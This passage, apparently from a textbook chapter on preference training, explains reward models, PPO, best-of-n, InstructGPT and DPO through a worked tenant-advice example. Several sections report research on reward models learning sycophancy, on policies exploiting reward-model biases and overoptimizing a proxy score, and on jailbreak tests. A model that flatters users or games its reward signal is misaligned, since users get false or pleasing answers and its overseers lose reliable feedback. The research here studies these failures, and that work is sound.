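The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. Real projects fall well short of this. Most prompts have at most a few answers, only one labeller may judge a given pair, and the network has to generalise from other prompts to score the rest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endlessly many answers and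 changes while the data are being collected. The Borda result therefore indicates what the loss pulls towards, but can't by itself predict a particular reward model's scores.

The kind of disagreement also matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores do rank answers by average value if the variation between people is random and of the same kind for every answer. Careless clicks average out in a large dataset, but differences in needs or values don't, and neither do mistakes that lean in one direction, such as the inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

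An experiment with Anthropic's comparisons gives some evidence of the problem in real data. In half of the comparisons workers chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time. The model trained on harmlessness did so only 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt. The model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, because nothing in its input showed which question the worker had been answering.

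They then trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where the comparisons conflict, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. The better version cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, but was two percentage points worse at recognising helpful answers. Without the cautious ranking, the new models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one.

### How accurate reward models are

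Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to test reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people had typed into chat models. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers and passes if the single right one gets the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Questions with several right answers use a different measure, which also penalizes large score gaps between equally good answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open reward model from Skywork AI, has the best result in their table. The table below compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google chat model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge.

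| What the prompts test | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Following exact instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Answering or refusing risky requests | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on the subject | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the Skywork series with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and put their effort into the data. They gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public collections, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, human labellers checked a small part under strict rules, using a search engine for factual claims. Language models judged the rest after reading similar pairs that people had already judged. The second stage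 used no human labellers, so a fairly small number of careful human judgments shaped a very large number of machine ones.

Predicting what people actually prefer is harder. On a test of real human preferences between two answers, the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is well below 84.1, but people often disagree about which answer is better. If labellers split 69 to 31 on the tenant's pair, a perfect reward model would score A higher and still fail to match the choices of 31% of them. InstructGPT's labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, so 70.6% may be close to what is achievable, though the two figures come from different pairs and different people.

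The Skywork model was still a standard point of comparison in 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that it averaged 85.6 over three tests, against 83.8 for a system with four times as many parameters that writes its own scoring rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also reports a higher average for the Skywork model, 90.3 against 87.2 for the paper's own rubric method, but the rubric method scored higher on exact instructions, 81.9 to 64.1. This fits the weakness in the table above. A single overall score is poorly suited to detecting one forbidden letter, which a rubric can list as a separate item.

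A reward model's high test score doesn't guarantee a good chat model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 candidate answers, and those with higher scores on RewardBench 2 generally picked better ones (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, every decent one produced a similar improvement, but some of the top scorers helped little because they came from a different family of language models than the policy. They concluded that developers should copy the best reward model's training recipe rather than the model itself.

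### What reward models learn by accident

Labellers favour accuracy and clarity, but training gives weight to any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. If labellers prefer thorough answers, and those answers are also longer, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to length itself.

Reward models' preference for longer answers is partly justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and that the relation flattens after about 100 tokens. It is hard to remove only the unjustified part of the preference. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. An older model picked the correct answer no better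 than chance at normal length but did well once the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, which their developers had trained to resist padding, sometimes scored the short wrong answer above the long correct one.

Formatting and other aspects of style cause similar problems. RM-Bench tests whether style distracts a reward model from content, using pairs of answers sorted into three levels of difficulty. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an earlier 27B Skywork model chose correctly on 88.9% of the easy pairs and 42.1% of the hard ones. Guessing would give about 50%, so the score on the hard pairs suggests that something was steering the model towards the worse answer. The newer 8B model reached 86.5% on the hard pairs, so better data can remove much of this bias.

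All five models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Putting the same phrase in front of correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. This matters for the tenant because answer A includes the caveat that penalties depend on where the tenant lives, while answer B states a false rule with complete confidence.

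The best-known bias is towards flattery and agreement, which researchers call *sycophancy*. It became famous in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, according to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how such a preference passes through the Bradley–Terry model. If labellers systematically favour answers that affirm what the user already believes, the trained reward model gives those answers higher scores, even when the belief is false. The paper contrasts this with a reward from a program that checks correctness, which would favour agreement only if somebody had written the check badly. A reward model that favours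 agreement may have accurately learned the preferences in its comparisons.

A controlled test supports the causal claim. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding a flattering phrase to part of a human preference dataset so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of the better answer. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the altered data lost accuracy, most of all when the researchers had altered a large share. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and found that sycophancy persists in state-of-the-art models.

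Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases after training. They averaged the hidden states of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and deleted the resulting direction from the reward model's hidden states. This reduced the length bias and, with suitable examples, the penalty on expressing doubt, without much loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for sycophancy, which no single direction captured. The biases are also connected. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or flattery also became worse on the other. A developer who corrects only the length bias may therefore get shorter answers that flatter the user more.

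## How reinforcement learning makes a model follow the scores

A reward model only scores answers, so the developer still has to change the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, and decide how much more likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two possible answers, and the *reference model*, the model before preference training, gives the tenant answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, so training should favour A.

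### The objective

In its standard form, RLHF trains the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × KL penalty

The average score weights each answer's score by how often the policy gives that answer. For the reference model, it is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.56. A policy that always gave A would average 1.2, and without the penalty, training would push the model toward that policy.

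Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why always giving the top answer is bad even when the scores are perfect. A policy that only maximised the score would put all its probability on the best answer to each prompt, so everyone who asked for a poem about a goldfish would get the same poem. They call this *distribution collapse*, and cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive.

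The *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model:

KL = sum over all answers of: trained probability × ln(trained probability / reference probability)

The KL divergence is zero if the policy still matches the starting model. If the starting model gives A 20% of the time, a policy that gives A 55% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.2) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.8), or 0.30. A policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of 1.61.

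The number β controls how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The higher β is, the better an answer's score must be to raise its probability by a given amount. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this objective to language models, describes either keeping β constant or adjusting it during training to hold the KL at a chosen value.

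The penalty also guards against errors in the reward model. Labellers mostly judged answers like the reference model's, so the scores become less reliable as the policy's answers become less similar to those.

### The exact solution

At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This holds only if the score minus β × ln(trained probability / reference probability) is the same for every answer. Solving for the trained probability gives

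trained probability = reference probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the top line over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 0.5, answer A gets 0.2 × exp(2.4) = 2.20 and answer B gets 0.8 × exp(0.8) = 1.78, so A's share of the total is 0.55. As a check, A's score minus its penalty is 1.2 − 0.5 × ln(0.55/0.2) = 0.69, and B's is also 0.69.

| β | Trained probability of A | Average score | KL |
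|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

The same comparisons and reward model can therefore produce a policy that still usually makes the false claim about double repayment or one that almost never does, depending on β. The developer, not the labellers, chooses β.

The trained policy doesn't copy the labellers' vote either. A score gap of 0.8 means that 69% of labellers prefer A, or odds of 2.23 to 1. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds by the labellers' odds. The reference model's odds for A were 1 to 4, so the trained odds are 0.25 × 2.23 = 0.56, and the policy gives A only 36% of the time. The policy would match the labellers' 69% if β were about 0.37.

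As in the Bradley–Terry model, only the differences between scores matter. An answer with no probability under the reference model keeps none, however high its score, so training can only redistribute probability among answers the reference model could already produce.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, and the exponential of the score is the evidence. They conclude that the name "reinforcement learning" is slightly misleading for this procedure. Maximising reward without the KL term degrades the model, while related methods that minimise a KL divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They concede that their view gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

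### One round of PPO

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Developers instead move toward the solution in steps. The classic method is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In the tenant example, with β at 0.5, a round goes as follows.

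1. **Sample.** The current policy answers a batch of prompts. Say it answers the tenant ten times and produces A twice and B eight times.
2. **Score.** The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts β × ln(policy probability / reference probability). The policy has not moved yet, so the subtraction is zero and the scores stay at 1.2 and 0.4.
3. **Compute the advantage.** An answer's *advantage* is how much better it scored than expected. A separate network, the *value function*, learns to predict the expected score, here 0.56. The advantage of A is +0.64 and that of B is −0.16. Using raw scores would push both answers up, since both are positive, and the difference between them would emerge more slowly from the noise.
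4. **Take a clipped update.** The program raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits.

The limits work through the ratio between an answer's new probability and its probability when it was sampled. For each answer, PPO maximises the smaller of ratio × advantage and clipped ratio × advantage, where the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The objective gains nothing more from the two A samples once A's probability reaches 0.24 (1.2 × 0.2), or from the eight B samples once B's falls to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). Since the two probabilities sum to 1, this round gives no reason to raise A's above 0.36.

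The clip is there because the samples come from the policy before the update, and estimates based on them get less accurate as the policy changes. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues averaged 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no limit. The second average is negative because one robot did far worse than a random policy.

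Suppose A's probability is 0.36 when the next round begins. The KL term is no longer zero, and subtracting it leaves A with a reward of 0.91 and B with 0.51, so the gap between them has halved from 0.8 to 0.4. When A's probability reaches 0.55, both rewards are 0.69 after the subtraction, so the advantages are zero and the policy stops changing. This is the exact solution from the table.

A real policy writes token by token, so PPO computes ratios and advantages for each token. The reward model scores only the finished answer, but the value function predicts that score from the text so far. If the prediction drops at the words that promise double repayment, those words get a negative advantage, while the sympathetic opening may not. The prediction will drop there only if the reward model has learned to score answers lower for such claims.

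In PPO with a KL penalty, the clip limits how far the policy moves in one round, and the penalty, weighted by β, limits how far it drifts from the reference model overall. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the clipped form, and describes the clip as a computationally light approximation to a strict limit on the size of each update.

### Picking the best of n

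A developer can also use the scores without training the policy. The model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the best. With four draws the tenant gets A 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and with sixteen, 97%. Like β, *n* controls how strongly the method favours high scores, and a larger *n* favours them more. The KL divergence of the chosen answers from the reference model is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n when no two answers tie, which is 0.6 for four draws and 5.9 for a thousand.

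Best-of-*n* sampling is simple and stays close to what the model would have written anyway. Researchers like it for experiments because it needs no training run. But every reply takes *n* replies' worth of computing, while PPO does its extra computing once, during training.

### InstructGPT from end to end

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired labellers through Upwork and Scale AI and chose them by four criteria: agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, agreement on how to rank answers, the quality of the candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts, and the topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used the last criterion because, they said, they could not legally hire by demographic group. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Of the 19 labellers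 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

The researchers did not screen a second group of labellers or train on their judgments. These labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened labellers, at 73%. So the screening did not make labellers agree more, though its main purpose was to find people who noticed harmful content.

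| Stage | What people did | Training prompts written by labellers | Training prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Wrote answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing beyond the prompts | 0 | 31,144 |

The customers were people trying out OpenAI's models on a web page called the Playground, where they repeatedly saw a notice that their prompts could be used for training. Because of cost, the researchers had only one labeller judge most comparisons.

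"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The value function started as a copy of the reward model. Each policy then wrote 256,000 answers, and no person judged any of them during training. Rankings for about 33,000 prompts supplied the signal for nearly eight times as many answers.

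PPO ran with a clip range of 0.2 and a β of 0.02. On the tenant's scores, the exact solution at that β would give A almost every time. A finite run may not reach that solution, so a small β has a much milder effect in a short run than the formula alone suggests.

The trained policies did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on these tests. Mixing in ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data worked better, and the published InstructGPT models include it.

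On prompts from customers whose data had stayed out of training, labellers then preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The largest model's supervised and reinforcement learning stages used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pre-training had used.

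The comparison with GPT-3 overstates what the rankings achieved, because the small InstructGPT model had also learned from 13,000 written answers. Supervised training alone already beat GPT-3, and reinforcement learning added a further gain. A lesser concern is that the test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which favours InstructGPT, but the result barely changed on prompts written for GPT-3. Labellers who had not supplied training data also liked the InstructGPT models about as much as those who had.

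Labelling instructions also affected how the model answered. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed some factors, instead of saying that the pumpkin would be destroyed. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, a reasonable instruction that led the reward model to favour hedged answers.

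During training, labellers also had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they had to do the reverse. The training instructions would have justified choosing the kind answer B, but in the evaluation the same labeller would have had to mark it down, because the instructions listed legal advice as a high-stakes subject.

### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

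A policy that keeps raising its score eventually produces answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. This is *overoptimization*, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive, because fresh judgments are needed at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the truth and called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized policies against a proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and tracked both scores as the KL grew. The proxy's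 score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

Two short formulas fitted the gold curves well. With *d* for the square root of the KL, and *a* and *b* for numbers that depend on the proxy:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

For example, with made-up values of 1 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, the best-of-n gold score reaches a peak of 1.25 at a KL of 6.25, and the whole gain is gone by a KL of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held. Larger proxy reward models lowered *b*, so the gold score began to fall at a higher KL. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same KL, although they tried only two policy sizes.

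They give two explanations for why progress slows and then turns into decline. Part of any proxy's score is noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this slows progress but can't reverse it. The decline probably comes from answers unlike any in the comparisons. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length keeps rewarding it even when extra words no longer help.

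A riddle from the study shows what this looks like. The prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers drawn | Answer the proxy liked best | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Gao and colleagues point out that the curves are clean only when averaged over many prompts. The last row also shows a weakness in the set-up, because the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge and most people would not.

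The KL penalty is standard practice, but in these experiments it worked like stopping the run sooner. Although a larger β made training settle earlier, the gold score at any given KL was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings, and they did not test the penalty's other purpose, keeping answers varied.

The proxies improved with more comparisons, but barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many different comparisons gave a substantial improvement, while running through the same ones four times changed nothing. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also help. If a developer splits the same total distance *d* into *k* stages and trains a new reward model at each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gain of b × d × ln(k), as long as *a* and *b* stay constant. This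 fits Anthropic's experience with weekly retraining, though Gao and colleagues did not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, including DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in *d* did about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve is still uncertain.

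Gao and colleagues gave no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Their reasoning is that comparisons can at most identify the best of the answers compared, and the best of a large random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. In the pure form of the rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by about 40%. The KL a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a lower limit wastes information and a higher one risks overoptimization.

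Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, against 80.3% for growth with the square root of the number of comparisons and 57.1% for growth in proportion to it. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish it from the rule for that proxy, and it fit marginally better with noisy labels. Both imply steeply diminishing returns. Gains still grew slowly when random noise changed a third of the labels. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers instead of training policies with PPO, and they name real policies and human preferences as the next things to test.

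In both synthetic studies the gold model is right by definition, whereas human labellers can prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues call this difference the main limitation of their study. If most labellers had believed the promise of double repayment and chosen B, more comparisons would have widened B's lead in the reward model's scores, and a gold model built from the same people's choices would have scored the result as an improvement.

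## How DPO trains on comparisons without a reward model

RLHF uses the comparisons to train a reward model, then uses that model's scores to train the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons in one stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starting from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. This solution is a formula that gives the best policy for any set of scores. Rearranged, it gives the scores for which a given policy would be best, so a policy can serve as its own reward model.

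### The derivation

The exact solution is

trained probability = reference probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

score = β × ln(trained probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

This holds for the tenant's pair. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives answer A 55% of the time and answer B 45%, and Z is 3.98. For A, the first term is 0.5 × ln(0.55/0.2) = 0.51 and the second is 0.5 × ln(3.98) = 0.69, which add up to the original score of 1.2. For B, the terms are −0.29 and 0.69, which add up to its original score of 0.4.

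Z is the obstacle, because it sums over every possible answer to the prompt. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and β × ln Z is the same for both answers. It cancels in the subtraction, leaving

*d* = β × [ln(trained probability of A / reference probability of A) − ln(trained probability of B / reference probability of B)]

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

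A program can compute everything on the right by running an answer through the policy and the reference model to get its probability under each. The answer's *implied score* is β × ln(trained probability / reference probability). It is 0.51 for A and −0.29 for B, so the gap is 0.8, as before.

So far the formula describes the best policy. DPO puts the current policy in its place and adjusts it until the formula predicts the labellers' choices. The loss is the one that trains a reward model, −ln P(the labeller's choice), or

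loss = ln(1 + exp(−*d*))

where *d* is now the preferred answer's implied score minus the rejected one's. The policy writes nothing during training. For each comparison, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in both answers, under both models, and computes the loss. The published code is a short function.

The slope of the loss shows what one comparison does. It raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight

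β × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the policy currently implies for the labeller's choice. As with a reward model, the push shrinks as *p* grows. The weight matters, because in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments a simpler method, which raised one answer and lowered the other without it, could make the model degenerate.

They also proved that this substitution loses nothing in principle. As long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, for any set of scores there is a policy whose implied scores match it, apart from a constant for each prompt. That constant affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

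### The tenant's pair, step by step

Before training, the policy is the reference model, so both implied scores are zero, the predicted chance of A is 50%, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training raises A's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers B's from 0.8 to 0.7. Then *d* is 0.5 × [ln(0.3/0.2) − ln(0.7/0.8)] = 0.27, the predicted chance of A rises to 57%, and the loss when the labeller chose A falls to 0.567.

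| Policy's probability of A | Implied chance that a labeller prefers A | Loss for a single label, A | Average loss when 69 choose A and 31 choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.30 | 57% | 0.567 | 0.651 |
| 0.55 | 69% | 0.373 | 0.619 |
| 0.90 | 86% | 0.154 | 0.710 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.976 |

With 100 labellers, the average loss is lowest when the policy gives A 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same β also reaches 55%, after training a reward model and running many rounds of sampling.

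With a single label, DPO's loss has no minimum and keeps falling as A's probability approaches 1, however large β is. A reward model's loss also has no minimum when labellers are unanimous. Many datasets, including InstructGPT's, have only one label for most comparisons. If the one labeller had picked B, the loss would push the policy just as far towards the false claim about double repayment. Developers limit the damage by taking small steps and stopping early, and other comparisons in the dataset may push the policy the other way.

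### Where the equality breaks down

DPO and RLHF give the same result if labellers have compared all the answers the policy might give, often enough to reveal the true split in preferences. But real datasets contain only two or a few answers per prompt. Suppose the reference model also sometimes gives answer C, the sympathetic note, which nobody has compared with any other answer.

| | A | B | C | Implied chance that A beats B |
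|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 50% |
| One trained policy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 69% |
| Another trained policy | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 69% |

The two trained policies have the same DPO loss because the loss depends only on how A's probability compares with B's. But the second policy almost always sends the tenant a note with no advice.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy reinforcement learning could reach with a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO also allows some policies that reinforcement learning would rule out. In their example, the reference model never gives one of the possible answers, yet a policy that gives it 90% of the time still has the lowest possible DPO loss. The KL penalty in RLHF would rule out that policy because it covers everything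 the policy writes, whereas the reference model enters the DPO loss only through the judged answers.

The theorem shows which policies the loss permits, but training may never reach the worst of them because it starts at the reference model and moves in small steps. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unjudged answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error.

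DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely. In the second made-up policy, A's probability has dropped from 0.18 to 0.05, although the labellers preferred A. The loss is low because B's probability dropped further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and show that it happens in real models. Even when they trained three small language models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every case. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03.

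Displacement does no harm when the probability goes to an answer that means the same thing, such as "yes" in lower case, but it can also go to an answer that means the opposite. When Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers and favours tokens whose lists align with its current hidden state. In Razin and colleagues' explanation, a comparison pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. Suppose each list had a single number for how negative the word is, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. "No" minus "Never" is −1, so training pushes the hidden state towards less negative words. "Never" loses most, "No" loses some and "Yes" gains, so the gap between "No" and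 "Never" widens, as the loss requires.

The effect is stronger when the model represents the two answers more similarly. Razin and colleagues used DPO-style training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented this by removing the comparisons whose two answers had the most similar hidden states, which worked better than adding ordinary supervised training to the loss. This is a problem for anyone who buys comparisons, because a labeller adds the most information by deciding between close answers, and some of those comparisons are the most likely to backfire.

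DPO also has trouble when a different model wrote the answers it trains on. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a public set of safety comparisons not drawn from its own answers, then had a separate evaluation model judge how often its replies were safe. The starting model was safe 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this only to 55.4%, while PPO reached 99.5% from the same start. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the dataset, so that it resembled the data, brought DPO to 71.8%. Discarding pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and then pairs in which both were safe, raised it to 95.8%, although the last cut made the model much less helpful. They also tried a variant that does need a reward model, in which the model wrote new answers, the reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the results. Two rounds of this brought the safety rate to 99.7%, but the model was still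 less helpful than the PPO one.

### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a classifier scored how positive the continuations were. The classifier also produced the comparisons, so the researchers knew the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. Since the two methods share an objective, PPO was probably optimizing it badly.

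GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, a useful check because GPT-4 tended to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. In the dialogue task, Rafailov and colleagues could not get a public PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model they had trained with DPO, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did as well or better. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters.

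Xu and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had used weak versions of PPO. They found that PPO improved when they rescaled the advantages, used much larger batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. On introductory programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after supervised training alone. PPO with small batches cut this to 18.0%, and PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%. The poor early results therefore came partly from PPO being easy to misconfigure.

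| Test | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (Rafailov and colleagues) | Wins against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4 | 61% | 57% |
| Chat, Llama-2-7B (Xu and colleagues) | Head-to-head wins, judged by GPT-4; 28% ties | 30% | 42% |
| Safety, Llama-2-7B (Xu and colleagues) | Replies judged safe | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Competitive programming, 34B model (Xu and colleagues) | Problems solved | 0.0% | 22.4% |

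The programming result is the most dramatic but the least relevant to human judgment, because PPO's reward there came from running the code against tests, with no reward model or labellers. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and after one pass its output was often meaningless. This is good evidence that DPO performs badly when every prompt needs an exact answer. The chat result is more relevant to the tenant's question, and the gap there is modest. Xu and colleagues' tuned PPO also changes the objective, since a moving reference model constrains the trained model less than a fixed one does.

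Later work explains how the two methods differ more than it shows which is better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF as making two approximations. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn choices between two answers into a score for each, and it relies on the reward model to score answers unlike those in the data. DPO keeps the first approximation but removes the second by removing the reward model. This description is a little generous to DPO, since Xu and colleagues' results on unjudged answers show the same error in the policy. But it explains why DPO has the same trouble with disagreement as the reward model. Both methods fit the same formula to the same choices, so DPO also loses a need that a fifth of tenants feel strongly.

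The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook gives direct methods their own chapter and contrasts their offline data with the online data used in reinforcement learning. This is a useful way to compare DPO with PPO. DPO trains on a fixed set of judgments and takes less compute than PPO, which keeps scoring the current policy's outputs during training.

### IPO: a loss that stops

Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimization* (IPO) to avoid both the Bradley–Terry assumption and DPO's endless push. IPO sets a fixed target for each comparison. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the loss, it is

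loss = (ln(preferred answer's trained probability / its reference probability) − ln(rejected answer's trained probability / its reference probability) − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is a number that the developer sets, with much the same job as β. The loss is zero when the first two terms differ by exactly 1/(2τ), and going further raises it again.

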